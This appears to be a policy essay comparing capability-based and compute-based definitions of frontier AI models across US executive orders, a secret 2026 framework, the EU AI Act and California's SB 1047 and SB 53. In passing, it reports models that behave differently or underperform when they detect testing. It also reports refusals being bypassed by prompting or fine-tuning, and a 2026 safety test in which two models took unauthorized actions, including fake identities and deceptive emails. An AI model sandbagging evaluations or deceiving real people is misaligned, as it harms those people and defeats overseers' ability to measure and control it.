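Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023, the month of the White House commitments. The paper defines a frontier model as a very capable foundation model whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". It gives these examples of such capabilities: enabling a non-expert to make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

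They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions they proposed, such as assessing a model's risks before training it, have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. They thought no model then in use had reached this level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Although they defined these models by danger, they suggested finding candidates by looking at models that advance the state of the art or, as a first step, at those trained with a very large amount of compute. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

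The definition leaves out narrow models, however dangerous. Researchers had already asked a drug-discovery system for toxic molecules and received over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with such systems. Whoever builds one intends the harm or at least foresees it, so that person is easier to hold liable. A foundation model that somebody could adapt to the same purpose would still meet the definition.

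"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. One is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A language model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more compute and data, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. It is clearer that nobody can test a model for every task it might be good at, and users keep finding abilities its developer missed.

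Misuse is also hard to prevent. Users find prompts that get around a model's refusals, and the same ability is often both useful and harmful. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair or exploit them, and the developer usually can't tell which a user is doing.

Finally, models spread beyond their original developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. Other developers commonly matched a new result within one or two years. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it.

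Together these reasons make a good case for acting before release, since a developer that overlooks an ability may be unable to remove it afterward. But if dangerous abilities are hard to detect, the definition is also hard to apply, because it depends on knowing which models have them.

### The capability definition in Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the idea into US policy in October 2023, under the name "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces the definition, which had four main elements:

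- The model learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (without labels written by people).
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had published a similar list that also included disinformation.

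The requirements for broad training data and a wide range of uses excluded specialized models. The minimum size has become less useful over time because it excludes a model with eight billion parameters even if that model can teach a beginner to make a nerve agent. Such a model becomes more likely every year as the cost of any given ability falls. The last requirement has no numerical threshold, so "easily modified" could mean an afternoon's extra training by a hobbyist or a month's work by a skilled team.

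A model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting the dangerous abilities. A chatbot trained to refuse every question about nerve agents, for example, still has the chemistry in its weights. A clever prompt may get it out, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to train the refusals away. If refusals had been enough to take a model out of scope, a developer could have avoided government scrutiny of a model with dangerous abilities by adding a safeguard that nobody outside the company had tested.

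*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes two ways of writing a capability definition. One sets exact criteria, which suits an agency that can update its rules often. The other describes the abilities in general terms and leaves the evaluation to whoever applies the definition later. Executive Order 14110 took the general approach. Until the Department of Commerce could write technical conditions, however, the order used a compute test to decide which companies had to report to the government.

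### How developers set capability thresholds

Companies that write safety frameworks need a more exact definition, because their staff have to decide whether a particular model may go on sale. The companies usually name a threat, set the level of ability at which that threat becomes serious, test models for that level, and decide in advance which safeguards to apply if a model reaches it.

Suppose a developer worries that people without training could use its model to make a dangerous virus. It decides that the model will cross the threshold if novices who use it complete at least twice as many steps of a simulated laboratory task as novices with only a search engine. In the test, the search-engine group completes 20% of the steps, which sets the threshold at 40%. The group with the model completes 45%, so the model has crossed it. The developer must now add the safeguards it chose beforehand,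 perhaps filters on questions about virology and tighter security for the weights, or withhold the model until those safeguards are ready.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that safety decisions may become ad hoc if thresholds aren't set in advance. It is easier to be strict about a model before it exists than after it has been built and promised to customers.

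The Forum compares three main kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Easy to measure | Misses small dangerous models and includes large harmless ones |
| Risk | Likelihood and size of the harm | Closest to what matters to society | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |
| Capability | Ability at a dangerous task | Closer to the harm than compute, easier to measure than risk | Can miss how people will use the model |

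Risk thresholds work in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because regulators have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record for risks like engineered pandemics. Somebody would also have to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, and the Forum thinks that decision calls for discussion well beyond the companies.

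The Frontier Model Forum therefore prefers capability thresholds as a compromise and would use compute only as a first filter, if at all. By February 2025, capability thresholds were the most common kind of threshold in safety frameworks. The Forum also sees promise in a variant that Meta used, which starts from an unacceptable outcome and scenarios that could lead to it. Testers then examine whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This test can be more lenient, because a model that only repeats information found in a good textbook would pass.

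The Forum's argument is sound but incomplete. Being "easier to measure than risk" is a low standard, and it leaves open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold. In the virus example, the answer depended on one experiment and on the choice of "twice as many" as the threshold. A company that sets its own threshold and runs its own test controls both of these factors. Risk also depends on who can use the model. A model skilled in virology poses less risk in a dozen vetted laboratories than in a free chatbot, even though its capability score is the same.

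### The US order of June 2026

The US government returned to a capability definition after Anthropic gave its Mythos model a limited release in April 2026. President Trump had rescinded Order 14110 at the start of his term. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that he planned to sign a new order on May 21 but pulled back, concerned that it would hurt American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final text allowed 30.

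Trump signed that text, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

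This definition is much narrower than the one in Order 14110 because it covers only hacking. A model that could design a pathogen or was good at deceiving its operators would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking.

The order also told the departments to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Many summaries wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, which comes after the release to partners. The aim is to let operators of essential systems, such as hospitals and banks, find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

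The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or approval for new models. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers that those who don't participate may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and went over it with selected companies at the White House on August 4, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that had seen it were largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks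 public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework from anonymous sources. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), these sources describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

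If these accounts are right, the framework loses much of the advantage of a capability definition. "State of the art" depends on how a model ranks against others, so it has the same problems as the comparative definitions, and "closed-source" describes only how the developer releases the model. A dangerous model could go unreviewed because a slightly better one exists, or because its developer plans to publish the weights.

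#### Open models

Three people familiar with the policy confirmed that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the policy to open models, according to *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

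The best argument for the exemption is that a voluntary scheme would achieve little, because many of the leading open models are Chinese and their developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The government could use trade restrictions or procurement rules instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, replied that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

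American companies that publish their weights are unsure whether the exemption helps them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the exemption spares them delays, but that some fear customers will prefer closed models that have a kind of government approval. Hoefer's argument explains why the framework can't reach Chinese developers, but not why an American company shouldn't be able to submit an open model for review.

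#### The argument over secrecy

The administration has offered little public defense of the secrecy. A White House official told Axios only that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified. Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark itself, which is classified. If the hacking tests were published, attackers could learn which methods worry the government most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold.

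De Mooy (2026), one of the critics, agrees in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that some technical detail should stay classified, but she wants public criteria that let a developer predict, before training ends, whether the government will review its model. She points to export controls on encryption, where for decades the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. She also wants a fixed time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which would reveal anything about hacking.

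Other critics argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, which have seen the rules, while smaller ones have to guess. More than 25 organizations from the left and right made this argument in September when they asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Guessing is less risky in a voluntary scheme than under a law with fines, since any developer can in principle ask the government about its model. But a start-up that was not at the meeting may not know whom to ask or what handing over its model would involve.

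The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is not voluntary. In June, two weeks after the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched it more widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could use such power to favor friendly companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, likewise told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence of pressure, though it came before the scheme existed.

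The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff could work with classified material, so the tests could stay secret, and the centers do not depend on AI developers for money.

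#### Developments in the autumn

The administration had still not released the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. It is also unclear which companies are taking part. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

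In October the White House launched a second initiative, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the companies may get permission to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and told developers to report incidents. In September, Axios had found that the August framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. It is unclear whether the task force will change the definition of a covered model.

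### The trouble with testing

Nobody can confidently apply a capability definition, secret or public, until someone has built and tested the model. By then the developer has already paid to build it and may be using it internally.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose the developer in the virus example first gives novices the model as a plain chatbot, and they complete 30% of the steps, below the 40% threshold. A second team then spends a month improving the prompts and connects the model to a database of laboratory methods, and the novices now complete 45%. The model has crossed the threshold even though its weights haven't changed. Anderljung and colleagues list several techniques that can raise a model's score, including extra training on a special subject, access to tools and simply telling the model to reason step by step. Users often discover such techniques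 after release, so a model that was below a threshold when it was released may later cross it.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that models sometimes behave differently in testing than in real use. If a model performs worse when it detects a test, its score understates what it can do. So while a high score shows that the model has an ability, a low score may only mean that these testers, with these tools, didn't bring it out.

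Thorough testing can itself be dangerous, because testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in July 2026 and also gave the models internet access. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Better isolation can reduce this danger, but testers may not see everything a model can do if it has no internet access.

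Supporters of capability definitions can reply that the tests, despite their faults, measure what the rules are meant to address, so even an imprecise result can be more useful than an exact measurement of something else. For example, two models could be trained with the same amount of compute, one mostly on novels and the other on virology papers and laboratory manuals. A compute threshold would not distinguish between them, and a ranking by general ability might place the one trained on novels higher. Only a test of dangerous skills is likely to show which one needs safeguards.

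The reply is convincing about which models need safeguards, but it doesn't help a developer that has to know its duties before training begins, so several people who favor capability tests would not use them alone. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. De Mooy also wants to combine a simple screen with tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer can estimate compute in advance, so the screen can determine which models to test. The tests can then determine which ones need safeguards, though a small model with a dangerous skill would still get past the screen.

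## Definitions by training compute

Many lawmakers prefer training compute to capability tests because developers can estimate it in advance. The think tank Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes it as the most common way for laws to define frontier models. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the US states that have passed such laws. These thresholds are less exact than they look because the laws differ in what they count toward them, and because developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations every year.

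### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model and uses the rule of six operations per parameter (weight) for each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the European threshold and a little more than a third of the American one. If the developer later used more than 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for further training, that would bring the model's total above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as well.

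Many recent models consist of separate parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters that a token passes through. The result is therefore also 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses a quarter of them for each token.

The other method starts from the computers:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

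Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilization. Together they would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10²³ a day, and finish training in 52 days.

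The developer can estimate training compute once using the parameter count and once using the logs, then compare the results. An outsider usually has neither and has to guess from the size of a data center and the time between releases, and the errors in these guesses multiply. For instance, many chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so someone who doesn't know which format the developer used can be wrong by a factor of two from that alone.

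### The European threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the category of models with systemic risk. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose such risks. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It weighs seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore describes exceeding the threshold as sufficient but not necessary for a model to fall into the category.

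Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a provider may estimate training compute by either of the two methods above, and the estimate should be accurate to within about 30%. The 400-billion-parameter model would be over the threshold anywhere within that margin, which runs from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵. But if a provider's estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

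The count includes the main training run and other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). The guidelines also give a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model that can produce text, speech, images or video as a general-purpose model.

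A company that alters somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the alteration takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

### The American thresholds

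President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ figure to American policy in October 2023. Its temporary compute test covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as virus genomes.

#### Two versions of SB 1047

California's legislature used the same threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but revised the accompanying criteria as the bill progressed. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The drafters added the second criterion because they expected better methods to make the threshold obsolete.

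After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the alternative and added a cost floor. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

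The performance test would have made the bill cover more models as methods improved, while the cost floor would have made it cover fewer as computing became cheaper. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs $139 million and the model is covered. If the price falls below $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and the model is exempt.

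Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

#### SB 53

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, with no minimum cost and no performance test. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The 400-billion-parameter model would become a frontier model if its developer used more than 6.4 × 10²⁵ additional operations to improve it.

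Under California's SB 53, anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer", whatever their revenue, and must publish a basic transparency report when releasing one. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, has more duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A start-up with no sales that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore a frontier developer but not a large one, while a small subsidiary of a technology giant that trains the same model is both. Summaries of the act disagree about whom it covers and from when. Even the summary at the top of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, mentions transparency reports only as a duty of large developers.

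The act took effect on January 1, 2026. Many summaries also include January 1, 2027, which is the deadline for the first of several annual reports by state agencies.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the $100 million revenue threshold.

SB 53 and the European rules treat companies that adapt another firm's model differently. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with little compute has a frontier model but, on the plain wording of the act, isn't a frontier developer.

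New York and Illinois adopted California's wording, so every US state that has defined frontier models currently uses the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

| Text | Threshold | Model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | More than 10²⁶; more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Not covered, unless mainly biological |
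| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10²⁶, or expected performance equal to a 10²⁶ model of 2024 | Covered if it performs well enough |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ and more than $100 million | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, rebuttable; Commission can add smaller models | Covered |
| SB 53 (in force since 2026) | More than 10²⁶; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |

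### How well 10²⁶ picks out the frontier

In May 2026 Epoch AI knew of three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projected that there would be over 200 by 2030. By then a 10²⁶ threshold would cover too many models to fit most people's idea of a frontier, including many from companies well behind the leaders. A law that used this threshold to regulate the most advanced systems would apply to a large part of the industry.

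The projection suggests that the threshold will eventually cover too many models, but new figures from Anthropic suggest that it already misses some frontier models. In the December 2026 article on pacing the frontier, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This casts some doubt on counts like Epoch's, which rely on estimates when a developer doesn't publish its training compute.

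It was initially unclear whether Kaplan's figure included reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on X that it did. If Anthropic counts compute the way the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. But nearly all the duties in SB 53 apply only to a developer's frontier models. The safety framework covers frontier models, and the transparency report is due when a company releases one. A developer must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models but is only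 "encouraged" to report those involving its other foundation models. So if Anthropic released a Claude model that outperformed every rival but took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the act would not require a transparency report on it.

The same figures worry people who want international agreements to slow AI down. Some of those plans depend on inspectors monitoring the few computing clusters big enough to train dangerous models, and backslashN fears that much smaller clusters may soon be enough, if they aren't already. Nesov is less worried. He estimates that methods that became available in 2026 make training about three times as compute-efficient, so a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still need about 10²⁶ operations. The two disagree about how much compute dangerous abilities require, and these estimates are one forum member's guesses about unpublished training runs.

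### Why the number and the ability drift apart

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI gives these figures in a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google has an interest in how regulators count compute, but the article relies mostly on published results. Since the Act was drafted, the link between compute and ability has weakened in several ways that need different remedies.

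#### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to train an equally good model falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, which is below even the European threshold, and with 10²⁴ FLOP after two. The compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the European threshold in about 15 months.

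Kaplan, who writes from inside a leading company, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which is consistent with the direction of this estimate.

SB 1047's performance test was meant to address this problem. If progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance sixfold each year, matching a 2026 model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2024. That is 13 times the threshold, so the May 2024 version of the bill would have covered the model, while SB 53 exempts it.

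#### Reasoning training

Reasoning training, done mostly by reinforcement learning, teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. It raises a model's scores far more than pretraining with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o using less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very hard science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the scores would have barely changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pretraining.

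The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 came from, and o1 also spends longer on each answer, which accounts for some of the improvement. R1-Zero gives better evidence because its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, published more. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the original model. Similarly, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

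SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in training compute but counts every operation equally. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model added reasoning training worth 10% of the original run, the official figure would rise from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain in ability could be as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1, but it would not be apparent from the total.

In Europe, this creates a gap in the rules for companies that modify models. Reasoning training that uses a tenth or even a fifth of the original compute is well below the one-third threshold, so a company could turn another firm's ordinary chatbot into a strong reasoner using its published weights, without becoming the provider of the resulting model.

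The gap between pretraining and reasoning training compute may shrink. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace cannot last long, since reasoning training would overtake pretraining within half a year. But as reasoning training takes up a larger share of compute, the total training compute count will reflect it more.

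#### Distillation and other models' compute

Developers often train a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a method called distillation. The student needs little training to perform well because the teacher has already done most of the learning. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Distillation has since become common among leading developers, partly because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth.

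Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it in-house, then distills from it a student model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and sells only the student. SB 53 counts a model's original training run and later modifications. On a natural reading, the student's total therefore excludes the teacher's training, so only the teacher is a frontier model, even though the student is the one that millions of people use.

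Synthetic data raises the same question. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Epoch AI notes that the EU's rules count the compute used to generate such data, while Order 14110 did not. Phi-4 is an extreme case, but other developers now use models to filter and improve training data or, as with the Chinese model Kimi K2, to design practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. This makes it hard to separate the training of one model from the use of another.

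Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also take a lot of compute to build. Epoch AI finds that regulators' counts omit this compute. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a better grading method for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

#### Compute spent on answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. For the 400-billion-parameter model, this is 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as many operations, and its answer to a hard question is often much better. The training compute is the same in both cases, 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

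Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model work with files and other software, which makes the model much better at programming without extra training.

### Small models and Newsom's objection

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that small, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model would be used in high-risk settings, and would burden even basic uses of a large model.

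The expert group he then appointed made a similar argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to the law firm FBM's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The firm interprets this to mean that a small model that helps people write malware should attract scrutiny, while a large one that only analyzes business data might not.

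Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but no cost floor. A reasonable explanation is that SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, so a mistake about which models it covers does less harm than it would have under the more demanding SB 1047. The legislature also acknowledged the threshold's weakness, finding in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

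Executive Order 14110 partly addressed the objection by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. This approach works when a dangerous specialty has its own kind of training data. It would not work for hacking, because models learn to attack software largely from the same code they learn to write software from.

### What supporters of compute thresholds reply

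#### Early and hard to dispute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, and an auditor can check it afterward. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that compute tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size does, and is hard to manipulate. No benchmark score or description has all these advantages, which matter most to a regulator that may have to prove its case.

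This is the best argument for compute, but it has weakened somewhat. A developer that keeps adding reinforcement learning after the main run may not know its final total at the start. Kaplan's remark about public estimates also suggests that the total is "hard to dispute" only for people with access to the company's records. Everyone else has to rely mostly on the developer's word. Even a regulator who knows that a model took exactly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations can be wrong about what it can do, because compute is an imperfect measure of ability.

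#### A first filter

Epoch AI, like LawAI and De Mooy, considers training compute useful as a first filter. Testing can then clear large models that are harmless, which answers the complaint that compute thresholds cover them. Europe's rebuttable presumption is such a filter.

Lawmakers can miss fewer dangerous models by setting a lower compute threshold. The EU's threshold, a tenth of California's, covers the 400-billion-parameter model and leaves more room to cover distilled ones, but it also puts more companies through the process. A separate way to include models, such as the Commission's power to designate smaller ones, is better suited to the occasional small but dangerous model, provided that somebody notices the danger in time.

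#### Thresholds can be updated

The Commission can amend the European threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, an early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of the developers it covers, but legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. Only the legislature can change California's threshold. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

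In principle, updating the compute threshold is a good way to account for better algorithms. Epoch AI agrees that regular updates could work if progress in pretraining were the only difficulty. They cannot account for distillation or tools, because the relevant compute is not counted.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on which models it wants to cover. It would have to lower the threshold about sixfold a year to keep covering models of the same ability. To keep covering only the leaders, it would have to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, a rate Epoch AI put at four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 24 to 30. The lower one better suits concerns about a particular danger, such as help with making a virus, while the higher one spares companies behind the frontier. SB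 53 leans toward the higher, since the department's task is to make the definition fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also consider whether developers can tell early on if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor keeping some kind of compute threshold, even if the number changes.

#### Rules for developers instead of models

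Regulators could use compute to identify companies and then apply the rules to everything those companies make. Epoch AI mentions regulating whole organizations as a way to avoid arguing over which operations count. If a company trained a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rules would cover the company, including its distilled students, its reasoning models and the tools it sells with them. They would also cover Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as long as Anthropic had trained at least one model with more. This would address most of the failures described here better than any change to the threshold.

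SB 53 partly creates such a system by defining a frontier developer, but it ties most of the duties to frontier models. If California extended the reporting duties to all of a frontier developer's most capable models, regardless of training compute, it could close much of the gap that Kaplan's figures show.

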